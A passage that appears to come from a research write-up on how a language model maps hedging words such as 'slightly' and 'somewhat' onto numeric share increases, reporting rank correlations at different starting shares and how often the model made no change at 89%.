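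The model can distinguish most of these words when the current share is low. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* also tested requests that stated the current share. When it was between 0% and 10%, the rank correlation between the expected strength of the word and the new share was above 0.91. When it was 75%, the median new share was 80% for all ten words, and the correlation was about zero. The loss of order at 75% therefore can't mean that the model doesn't represent the differences between the words.

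When the current share was 89%, the output had a different kind of threshold. The weaker words always led to a change, but several of the stronger ones never did. The model took no action in 121 of 300 runs, usually with the explanation that the shares had to add up to 100%.
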